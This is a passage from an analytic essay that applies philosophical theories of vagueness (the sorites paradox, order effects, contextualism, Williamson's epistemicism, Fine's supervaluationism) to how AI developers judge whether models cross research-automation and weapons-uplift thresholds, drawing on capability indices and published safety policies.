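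Vagueness is harder to find in the results, but it can easily enter through the question of how much help a replacement may need. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and reported that it sometimes finished a week's worth in less than a day with some "human handholding". New employees also need some help. Further tests would not settle whether a model that needs this much help is a drop-in replacement, because two people could agree on exactly how much help it needs and what the job involves, and still disagree.

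A better survey could separate these explanations. Anthropic could give all respondents the same records of a model's work and the same written definition of the job. If they then agreed, the earlier disagreement came from ambiguity or from their different experiences with the model. Scoring forecasts three months later would reveal poor calibration. Vagueness would be the best explanation for any remaining disagreement among people who had the same facts and used the words in the same sense. METR's proposals for finer options, neutral wording and a larger sample would make the answers more informative, but would not remove disagreement caused by vagueness.

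On the published evidence, ambiguity explains at least part of the February result, and nobody has shown that vagueness does. That could change as models improve. Anthropic expects such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". If models are approaching the threshold, clarifying the question should resolve fewer of the disagreements over time.

### Experiments on judging a series

Each survey asked about one model, but the people who answered had used its predecessors. In February, Anthropic also asked them to compare the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the previous improvement, and nobody thought the newer step was larger. Judging cases in order may affect where people draw a line.

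The philosopher Terence Horgan posed this problem as the forced march. People who never change their answer will end up denying that a million grains make a heap. But wherever they change it, they treat two cases differently and cannot point to a difference that justifies doing so. Horgan's argument is about logic, and it does not predict where people will switch.

Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley tested this in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013). They showed people coloured squares on the border between green and blue, or between yellow and orange, and looked for hysteresis, the tendency to keep using the first label for longer when the colours change in order. They found the opposite effect, enhanced contrast, in which people give up the first label sooner. This happened when people compared two colour names for a square or answered yes or no to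 a single name, but not when they matched colours.

Diana Raffman ran a related experiment with the vision scientists Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown. She reports hysteresis and enhanced contrast in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, and suggests that such order effects are a necessary feature of vague words. In hysteresis, someone who has just switched from "blue" to "green" and then goes back through the shades will call some of them green that they called blue a moment earlier.

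Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, changed how common the cases were instead of presenting them in order. In their first study, students saw 1,000 dots for half a second each, in random shades between purple and blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had not called blue before. Six further studies varied the design.

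| Study | People analysed | What changed | Effect on borderline cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | More called blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a clear warning | More called blue |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some told or paid to be consistent | More called blue |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rarer, gradually or suddenly | More called blue |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Fewer called blue |
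| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | More called threats |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | More rejected |

The fifth study most closely resembles a series of improving models. The share of dots from the blue half rose from 6% to 50%, and by the end people rejected some shades they had accepted as blue at the start. If staff react the same way as impressive AI work becomes more common, they will demand more of a model before saying it could replace a researcher, and so will report a crossing later.

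In their fourth study, Levari and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of a gradual change and a sudden one. This bears on frog-boiling, the idea that a change goes unnoticed because it is gradual. Anthropic uses the term in its February system card to explain why it does not rely on one of its biology tests to rule out danger. If the finding holds more widely, larger gaps between models would not keep a reviewer's standard from drifting.

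### From colours to AI models

These experiments do not establish that people who judge step by step generally switch late. The yes-or-no task in the study by Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley most resembles a determination, and people switched early in that task. Raffman found effects in both directions. Levari's fifth study points to late switching, but it had only 22 participants.

Other research on how prevalence affects judgment also gives mixed results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that, in most earlier work, people searching for rare targets became *less* willing to call an ambiguous item a target. If reviewers followed that pattern, they would become readier to report a crossing as capable models became more common. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Ammalainen and Eppinger, cites research in which some people, particularly older adults, seem not to shift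 their judgments at all.

In the colour experiments, everyone stops calling the squares blue by the time they are plainly green, so the experiments give little reason to fear that a reviewer would clear every model forever. A late switch is a more realistic worry, and even a delay of one or two models could be serious if the promised safeguards have to be in place before a model crosses the threshold.

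Experts judging models have some advantages over students judging dots, since they have a written definition and weeks to apply it, can discuss the case with colleagues, and judge a few models instead of a thousand dots. Yet a definition may not keep their standard from shifting. In Levari's third study, the shift persisted among students who were told to judge the same dot in the same way throughout, and among others who also competed for $10 prizes for consistency. Students' standards also shifted in the seventh study, which is closer to expert review because they played members of an ethics board and could take as long as they liked over each of 240 proposals.

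A company could adapt these experiments to check whether its own staff's standards drift. It could save records of work that a model did in February, remove the model's name, and mix them with newer records for staff to judge in September. If staff judged the February work more harshly than they had at the time, their standard would have risen.

Part of such a rise might be legitimate. As AI takes over routine tasks, junior researchers move on to other work, and a drop-in replacement has to be able to do that work too. Successive models could then improve every few months without ever catching up with the job, even if staff judged each one correctly. A fixed description of the job as of a stated date, like the 2024 date in OpenAI's comparison, would prevent this.

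### The contextualist reading

Contextualists see such shifts as a normal part of using vague words, and many would say the speakers made no mistake. Whether a shade counts as blue depends partly on the situation, including which other shades someone has just seen or is comparing it with. So a person can correctly call a borderline square blue on the way from blue to green, and green on the way back.

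The same reading fits the five employees in February. While filling in a form, one of them might have counted a model as a replacement if it could do most of the tasks. In a conversation about safeguards, the same person would think of the whole job, including the parts that go wrong. Both answers could be true by the standard used for each, and Anthropic would have changed the question more than it corrected an error.

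Contextualism also explains why the tolerance premise is so convincing. If the line never falls between the two models a reviewer is comparing, each step seems safe when the reviewer considers it, but no single situation makes all the steps safe together. A reviewer who compares a new model with its predecessor will tend to give them the same verdict, but comparing it with a human researcher may reveal a difference.

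The main objection to contextualism is that the paradox arises even when the context stays fixed. Suppose Anthropic wrote down one standard for replacing an entry-level researcher and applied it to every model in the series. The first model would fall short and the last would meet the standard. The contextualist must then either accept that some model is the first to meet it, which is the sharp boundary people find hard to believe, or use another theory to explain why no model is.

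A contextualist could reply that nobody can hold a context fixed through a series, because each new comparison changes it. The students who tried and failed to be consistent lend this some support. But those students were trying to keep to one standard, so by their own aim their later answers were mistakes. A company that has promised safeguards at a stated threshold has also committed to one standard. If its standard rises with each release, contextualists may be able to explain why every verdict seemed right at the time, but the company would still have failed to apply the threshold it announced.

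## The epistemicist response, tested on Anthropic's capability index

Epistemicists answer the question that troubles contextualists by saying that if Anthropic kept to one fixed standard, some model would be the first to meet it and every earlier model would fall short. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends this view at length and explains why nobody could tell where such a cutoff falls. His explanation suggests a policy for reviewers, and Anthropic's published capability scores are detailed enough to test it.

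### A line that nobody can find

Williamson keeps classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, so some case in a sorites series must be the first to have the property, say case k+1. The tolerance premise is that if one case lacks the property, the next case lacks it too. This fails for the step from case k to case k+1 but holds for every other step. In earlier steps both cases lack the property, and in later steps the first case already has it, so the premise holds trivially. The sorites argument needs the premise to hold at every step, so one failure is enough to break it.

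The boundary depends on how people use the word, so slightly different usage would have moved it slightly. Suppose it takes 41 grains to make a heap. Someone who says that 40 grains are not a heap is right. But if speakers had used the word a little more generously, 39 grains would have been enough. This person could not have detected the difference, so they would still have said that 40 grains are not a heap, and they would have been wrong. Williamson concludes that the person does not know that 40 grains are not a heap, because being right by luck is not knowledge.

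Judging by eye has a similar limit, as in Williamson's example of a stadium crowd. A spectator in a crowd of exactly 20,000 may believe there are fewer than 20,001 people, but this isn't knowledge, because the spectator would have believed the same if one more person had come in. The spectator can know there are fewer than 40,000, because no small change in the crowd would make that false. Knowledge requires this kind of distance from the boundary, which Williamson calls a margin for error.

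### The margin principle

In a series with small enough steps, the need for a margin gives a principle that differs from tolerance by one verb:

- Tolerance: if case n is below the line, case n+1 is below it.
- Margin: if someone *knows* that case n is below the line, case n+1 is below it.

The margin principle does not lead to the paradox. If someone knows that case 0 is below the line, the principle implies that case 1 is below it too. To reach case 2, someone would have to know that case 1 is below the line, and the principle does not guarantee that anyone knows this.

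The margin principle also explains why tolerance is so convincing. To refute tolerance by example, a person would have to know that some case n is below the line and that case n+1 is not. But if the person knows that case n is below the line, the principle implies that case n+1 is below it too. So although a counterexample exists, nobody can identify it, and it is easy to slide from "nobody could find an exception" to "there are no exceptions". A reviewer's own experience would encourage this mistake, because every time the reviewer knew that a model was below the threshold, the next small step was below it as well.

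Take eight models, of which the sixth is the first to cross the threshold, and let the margin for error be one step.

| Model | Position | The most a reviewer can know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Below | That the model is below, and that they know this |
| 4 | Below | That the model is below, but not that they know this |
| 5 | Below | Neither verdict |
| 6 | Crosses | Neither verdict |
| 7 and 8 | Crosses | That the model crosses |

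Knowing that one knows requires a second margin for error. The reviewer can know that model 4 is below the threshold but can't know that model 5, one step away, is below it, and so can't be sure that they know this about model 4. Each further layer of knowledge requires the model to be another step away from the threshold.

The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente objected that some cases seem to allow any number of layers of knowledge. For example, people know that a man with no hair is bald, know that they know it, and so on. With enough layers, the margin principle would apply at every step of the series and bring the paradox back. Williamson replied that the number of layers is limited even in the clearest cases. That is hard to believe about the bald man, but a reviewer of AI models will rarely need more than two layers.

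### How Anthropic scores its models

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, combines many benchmark results into one capability score per model. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic introduced its version in April 2026, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which both indices follow, Ho and colleagues model a score like this:

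expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known results, and it works even when some models have taken only some of the tests. The numbers have no natural unit, so Anthropic anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130.

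A benchmark provides little information about a model's capability when the model scores close to 100% on it. Under this formula, a small gain in capability changes a score of 50% about 13 times as much as it changes a score of 98%. In April, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave the shortage of hard benchmarks as one reason the model's index score was uncertain.

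Anthropic calculates a 95% interval for a model's score by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and measuring how much the score varies. The interval therefore reflects how much the score depends on which of the existing benchmarks are included, but not abilities that none of them test. Even as a measure of that dependence, it may be too narrow. For a plain average, the standard deviation across random 80% subsets is only half the usual standard error, and something similar may be true here.

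### Small steps inside wide intervals

In its September card, Anthropic gave scores for its three most recent leading models.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Width | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 9.16 | – |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 9.76 | 1.27 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 10.80 | 1.25 |

The gains are about an eighth of the width of the intervals, and each of the three scores lies inside all three intervals. Mythos 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and scored 2.52 points higher, a pace of about 11 points a year, so an interval 10 points wide covers most of a year's progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

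Anthropic has not named an AECI score at which a model would cross the research-automation threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the line is at 170 and that a reviewer uses the interval as a rough margin for error. The interval for Mythos 5.1 ends at 169, so the reviewer could still claim to know that it falls short. If the next model gained another 1.25 points and had an interval of the same size, its interval would end at 170.25. The reviewer could no longer rule out a crossing, even though the model's score would be almost 7 points below the line. With steps of that size, the score would not reach 170 until the seventh model after Mythos 5.1. The six models before it would all score below the line, but the reviewer could not know that they were below it.

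The intervals also extend further above the scores than below them, and the upper side matters more for safety. For Mythos 5.1, the interval runs from 3.8 points below the score to 7.0 above it, and the other two have a similar shape. This is probably because hard benchmarks are scarce, so a model that does very well on the available tests could be slightly better than they require or much better.

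### Shared errors and shifting scores

Models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. If leaving out one benchmark raises or lowers all three scores together, the gaps between them hardly change. An interval about 10 points wide corresponds to a standard error of roughly 2.5. If the errors of two models were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.6, and a gain of 1.25 could easily be noise. If the errors had a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference would be less than 0.4, and the same gain would be clear. Anthropic could publish an interval for each gain by calculating the gain in each of its 100 refits.

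Shared errors make it easier to compare two models but not to classify either of them. If the index scores all three models six points too low, it still ranks them correctly, but all three are six points closer to the threshold than they appear. A reviewer could know that Mythos 5.1 is better than Opus 5 without knowing which side of the threshold either one is on.

Anthropic also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change, and only scores from the same calculation can be properly compared. In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.29, with an interval from 157.32 to 165.39. By September its score had dropped 1.83 points to 159.46. The new score is well within the June interval, as Anthropic points out, but the drop is larger than either of the gains in the table. Someone who compared the September score for Opus 5 with the June score for Mythos 5 would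 conclude that the newer model was weaker.

### One jump or a faster climb

Mythos Preview scored above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, so the line through the scores appeared to bend upward. Anthropic measured the bend with a slope ratio in April, but did not know then whether the faster rise would continue.

If AI had begun to speed up its own development, each later model should have been further above the old trend than the one before. If Mythos Preview had instead benefited from a single advance, later models should have stayed about the same distance above the old trend. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview, and in September it found the same for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the jump was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

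Even with the uncertainty in the scores, this is fairly good evidence against a doubling. If the pace had doubled from 11 points a year when Mythos Preview came out in April, Mythos 5.1 would have scored more than 4 points above the shifted trend. Anthropic should have been able to detect that difference if the models' errors are largely shared. The evidence against a 50% increase in pace is much weaker, because it would have added only about 2 points by September.

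Another reason for caution is that the trend appears to leave out the unreleased Model 2, since the September card calls Opus 5 the "previous frontier". A trend in released models can stay steady while a developer withholds its strongest models.

Second, an index can start rising faster for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and turned more to reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore uses its index mainly to rule out acceleration. If the scores do not start rising faster, Anthropic infers that AI is probably not accelerating progress, and if they do, it looks for the cause.

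### Google DeepMind's finding

Google DeepMind made a similar judgment in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

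So both companies saw a model score above the trend and attributed the gain to something other than AI. Their explanations may well be correct, but they come from the companies' own knowledge of how they built the models and can't be confirmed from the index.

In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This and the earlier statement could both be true, because progress might have slowed without help from AI, in which case AI could be a major factor in a steady rise. Anthropic says something similar about its own research. An index of how fast models improved can't show how fast they would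 have improved without AI.

### Acting before the line

Williamson also holds that people should assert only what they know. On that view, a developer should publish "this model does not cross the threshold" only if it knows this, and should give neither verdict on a model that is too close to call. It must still decide whether to add safeguards, and epistemicism does not settle that. A developer could accept epistemicism and still wait to add them until it knows that a model has crossed.

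The argument against waiting depends on how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to act early. Suppose adding safeguards means a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 20 if the model has crossed. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%. If missing a crossing is that much worse, a developer should treat a threshold as crossed once it cannot know that the model is still below. These losses are hard to estimate. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" and treated them as a rough indication of scale.

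Google DeepMind builds a buffer of this kind into its Frontier Safety Framework. For each dangerous level of ability, which it calls a critical capability level, the company sets a lower alert threshold on its tests. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, its successor may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company sped up its work on protections.

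This sort of alert threshold allows for progress between tests. A cautious developer also needs Williamson's margin, which allows for ignorance about the current model. On the AECI, the interval for Mythos 5.1 reaches about 7 points above its score, and three months of progress at the recent pace would add nearly 3 more. A cautious developer that tested every three months would therefore act when a model scored within about 10 points of the line. Mythos 5.1 is already that close to the invented line at 170.

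Anthropic comes nearest to this policy with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the first of Anthropic's two thresholds for these weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In September, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. Mythos 5.1 had mixed test results. It beat the score that Anthropic considers notable on two long virology tasks, but in a test of designing DNA that evades screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having reached CB-1, and it did the same with Mythos 5.1 because the new model was generally more capable. Anthropic therefore gave it the matching protections, including security against theft and classifiers that block dangerous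 exchanges.

It is safe to carry the CB-1 treatment forward to a stronger model, because a model that is more capable in the relevant skills than one above the line is also above it. The treatment also makes the exact verdict less important. Anthropic says that when the safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. But people may forget that the treatment is a precaution. The executive summary of the September card says that Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 to *have* CB-1 capabilities, while the detailed sections say only that it may have them.

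Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has not reached the second threshold, CB-2, which concerns help with novel weapons. It still gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5. A developer can thus add safeguards as a model approaches a threshold, without having to decide whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic has been less cautious about research automation, stating plainly that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. It can plausibly claim to know that the model could not replace its entire research staff, since Claude led only about a quarter of the research in August, and under supervision. It has a weaker claim to know that AI has not already doubled the pace of progress, because it admits it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. For this second condition, the policy would favour adopting at least the less burdensome precautions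 now. In Anthropic's defence, it said in April that it intended the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme, so a slightly late verdict might do limited harm.

### What could fix the line

Epistemicists must explain how a phrase like "dramatic acceleration" could have an exact boundary. With "heap", they can appeal to centuries of use by millions of speakers. But "dramatic acceleration" is a recent term in Anthropic's policy, and few people apply it. It seems incredible that their usage has fixed a boundary that includes one pace and excludes another a thousandth slower.

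An epistemicist can reply that the phrase consists of ordinary English words with a history of use, and that Anthropic's explanations and examples narrow its meaning further. Usage may also fix a line in a way nobody can trace. These points show that a hidden line is possible, but they give little reason to believe in one here. The view that Anthropic has left part of the question undecided is at least as natural.

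If the epistemicist is right, a small group of users also has unusual power over where the line falls. Anthropic's staff account for much of the phrase's use, so if they keep declining to call faster and faster progress "dramatic", the boundary may move up with their usage. They could then keep their verdicts true by changing what the words mean. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to apply the phrase as people understood it when the company made its promise.

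Acting early means treating a model as having crossed the threshold once the developer cannot know that it is below. This policy does not depend on a sharp, hidden boundary. Supervaluationists think it is neither true that a borderline model is below the threshold nor true that it is above. If they are right, nobody can know that such a model is below, because nobody can know something that isn't true, so the policy still treats the model as having crossed.

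### The edge of the buffer

The buffer also has a vague edge. A reviewer has to notice when they stop knowing that models are below the threshold, but they can know that a model is below it without knowing that they know, as with model 4 in the earlier table. A forced march could start again at this earlier point. Each model would seem only slightly harder to rule out than the last, so the reviewer would never decide that it was time to act.

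Part of the answer is that a mistake at the edge of the buffer does less harm. If the buffer is several steps wide, a reviewer who acts one model too late is still some distance from the threshold. Without a buffer, the same delay would have let a model cross the threshold unprotected. The buffer does not help if the reviewer keeps delaying.

To stop that, a developer could choose an exact trigger, such as the top of the interval reaching a stated score. Between June and September, the top of the interval for Mythos 5 moved only from 165.39 to 165.46, while the score fell by 1.83 points. The recalculation would hardly have affected a trigger based on the top of the interval, though one example does not show that the top will always be so stable. An exact trigger is a stipulated cut-off, so a developer that adopts one no longer relies on epistemicism alone to draw the line.

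### Ordinary measurement error

Much of a reviewer's uncertainty is unrelated to vague words. Some of it comes from ordinary mistakes that can be fixed. In June, Anthropic reported a flaw in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used whichever type of processor was available, which affected the measured speed. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, the speedup for Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to about 51 times, while the result for Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

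Better evidence would also reduce most of the uncertainty in the AECI intervals. More benchmarks at the right difficulty would narrow them. The index may also not measure the right thing. It ranks Mythos 5.1 above Opus 5, but Opus 5 did slightly better on CoBench, Anthropic's internal test of diagnosing problems. Neither ranking directly measures whether a model could replace a researcher, and better evidence would reduce that uncertainty too.

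An epistemicist can accept all this, because any inexact judgment needs a margin. The spectator in the stadium needs one despite knowing exactly what "20,000" means. Vagueness adds a second margin, which would remain even if the measurements were perfect. Suppose the way people use "dramatic acceleration" puts the line somewhere between 168 and 172 on the index, but no one can tell where. Even with perfect tests, a reviewer couldn't classify a model that scored 170. At 1.25 points per model, about three models in a row would fall in that range.

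With intervals of 10 points, Anthropic would currently gain more from harder benchmarks than from a sharper definition. That would change as the tests improved, because no benchmark could reduce the four points that come from the definition's wording.

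## The supervaluationist response, tested on the clause about doubled progress

Supervaluationists hold that there is no hidden line to find, so the uncertainty left after perfect testing is not ignorance. Kit Fine gave this view its classic statement. Anthropic's clause about doubled progress is a good test of the view because the company has reworded the clause and has published figures for one model that seem to support opposite conclusions.

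### Truth on every sharpening

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Speakers have settled how a vague word applies to some cases and left others open. A sharpening is a way they could decide all the open cases without changing the settled ones. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening because, in Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

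A simpler theory would add a third truth value, "indefinite", for borderline cases. Fine rejected this with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, while "the blob is pink and pink" is as indefinite as "the blob is pink". Both sentences join two indefinite claims with "and", so the truth value of the whole must depend on how the claims are related as well as on their individual truth values.

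Fine calls these links penumbral connections. Some are between words, such as pink and red, and others are between cases of a single word. For example, if a borderline man counts as bald, so does anyone with less hair. Every acceptable sharpening has to respect these connections.

An invented example shows how supervaluationism affects the sorites argument. Anthropic's clause requires the automation of research to be "substantially" responsible for a doubling of progress. Suppose that progress has doubled at all four releases below, that AI's share of the credit rises with each release, and that "substantially" can acceptably mean at least a quarter, at least a third or at least half.

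| Release | AI's share | Crosses if a quarter is enough | Crosses if a third is enough | Crosses if half is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | No | No | No |
| B | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| C | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Release A is below the threshold on every sharpening and D crosses it on every sharpening, so both verdicts are true. B and C are borderline. "Some release is the first to cross" is also true, because each column has a first "yes". But the first "yes" is B in one column, C in the next and D in the last, so it is neither true nor false of any of these three releases that it is the first to cross.

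The tolerance premise is false, because every column changes from "no" to "yes" somewhere, but no single step of the argument is false. "If B does not cross, C does not cross" fails only when the line is at a third, so it is neither true nor false, and the other two steps are similar. This would explain why people can't point to the step where the argument goes wrong.

Fine suggested that people also believe the tolerance premise because any particular breaking point seems arbitrary. He replied that the straw that breaks a camel's back seems just as arbitrary, even though a broken back isn't vague.

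The usual objection is that "some release is the first" cannot be true unless it is true of a particular release. Fine answered with an ambiguous sentence, "John went to the bank", said of a man who has gone to a river to fish. "Either John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money, but neither half is true on both meanings. An "either–or" sentence can therefore be true on every reading even if neither half is. The example shows that this pattern is coherent, but not that vague words follow it. Fine later became dissatisfied with the theory and now thinks that vagueness belongs to a range of cases, not to a single borderline case.

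### Three versions of the clause

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* set the threshold at the point where a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out that this threshold replaced two in the previous policy. Anthropic dropped the lower one, about automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept a formula it had already used for the higher one.

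Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2. It added the replacement of the whole research staff as a separate way to cross the threshold and defined the doubling more fully. Two things now had to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
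- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is substantially responsible, in such a way that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubled progress means something like an 81-fold scaleup in one year, not an 18-fold one.

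The example also shows why the condition is so demanding. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for total progress to double. Anthropic adds that doubling total progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

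Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has a stricter comparison. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed, without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also "seem likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

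Suppose progress on some index has been 14 points a year and would now slow to 7 without AI, but AI keeps it at 14. The condition is met under version 3.1, because progress is double the expected rate, but not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. The case is plausible, since Anthropic judged in August that recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress.

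Version 3.4 excludes some cases that met the old comparison, so the rewording is not a sharpening by Fine's standard, under which making a word more precise settles open cases and leaves settled ones unchanged. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the change, because the threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop in which progress keeps getting faster, and a steady pace is poor evidence of one. But readers comparing the April and September verdicts should know that the later ones are based on a slightly different criterion.

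The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of multiplier. Compared with the years before April 2024, the pace of progress on Epoch AI's public index had nearly doubled, but no one claimed that AI had automated research.

### The figures for Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic tested whether its models had begun to improve faster. It used scores on its capability index, the AECI, taking only each model's best-scoring configuration and leaving out models that did not advance the company's frontier. It then chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

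Anthropic compared the slopes before and after a breakpoint, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from about 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the ratios differ because the later slopes do. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only two months and a single improvement, from that model to Mythos Preview.

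Anthropic also tried removing groups of benchmarks and models, and recalculated the index as it would have looked at each earlier release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI help. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. The company combined this with its estimates of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that AI was multiplying overall progress by less than 2.

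| Measure | Result | At least double? | Role in the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff productivity, compared with no AI | About 4× | Yes | None, since version 3.1 |
| Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86× | No | Evidence of faster progress, whatever the cause |
| Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.3× | Yes | Evidence of faster progress, whatever the cause |
| Effect of AI on overall progress | Below 2× | No | The quantity that Anthropic wants to limit |

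Mythos Preview counts as having crossed the threshold if the clause is about productivity, or if it is about the raw trend and the reviewer puts the break at Opus 4.6. It did not cross on the measure Anthropic considers right.

Anthropic gave four reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace of progress. The most direct was its interviews with the people behind the advances. This reason is also the hardest for outsiders to check because the details are sensitive, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more information.

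Another reason was that any help from AI must have come from earlier models. That is a good argument that Mythos Preview was not responsible for any speed-up, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was below the threshold. Since version 3.1, the clause has concerned the pace of AI progress rather than what one model can do. If earlier Claude models had doubled the pace, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold whichever model it was assessing in April.

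Anthropic also relied on its estimate that productivity would have to rise about another tenfold, to around 40 times, before progress doubled. To see how much depends on this estimate, suppose a simple model in which progress is multiplied by productivity raised to a fixed power. If 40-fold productivity doubles progress, the power is about 0.19, and 4-fold productivity multiplies progress by 1.3. If the power were 0.5, 4-fold productivity would double progress. Anthropic did not publish the figure it used.

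Its remaining reason was that the early claims of major contributions had turned out, when checked, to describe smaller ones. But it acknowledged a selection bias, since it investigated only positive claims and would have missed a contribution that everyone had overlooked.

### Sharpenings, ambiguity and choices of method

Disagreement among sharpenings would make Mythos Preview a borderline case, but most of the disagreement in the table of results has other sources.

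Fine separates vagueness from ambiguity with invented words for numbers. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. The word is vague, because the rule leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. If the word instead has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it is ambiguous, because 15 is nice under the second but not under the first. Fine compares ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of each other, and vagueness to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

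The clause about doubled progress could refer to researchers' productivity or to progress in AI itself, and Anthropic said in April that it meant the second. The timing was a little awkward, because Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading five days before publishing a survey whose results would have met the threshold on that reading, and staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. But Anthropic explained that readers had asked for clarification, and "AI progress" is a more natural description of better AI than of more productive researchers.

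The two slope ratios differ because of a choice of method. Both are estimates of how much faster the models were improving, so at least one of them is wrong, and more data can help to show which. The scores of later models suggested that the ratio of 4.3 mostly reflected a single jump. More data could not have settled a disagreement between two sharpenings, because neither of them is mistaken.

The breakpoint does raise one question of meaning, which is how long a faster pace has to last. The policy explains doubling as two years' progress in one year, so a two-month burst is not enough unless Anthropic expects the pace to continue.

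Several terms in the clause do have acceptable sharpenings. "Aggregate capabilities" does not fix how much coding should count compared with scientific reasoning. A "plausible" explanation might need a 10% chance of being true, or a 30% chance. The example with releases A to D showed how "substantially attributable" is unclear.

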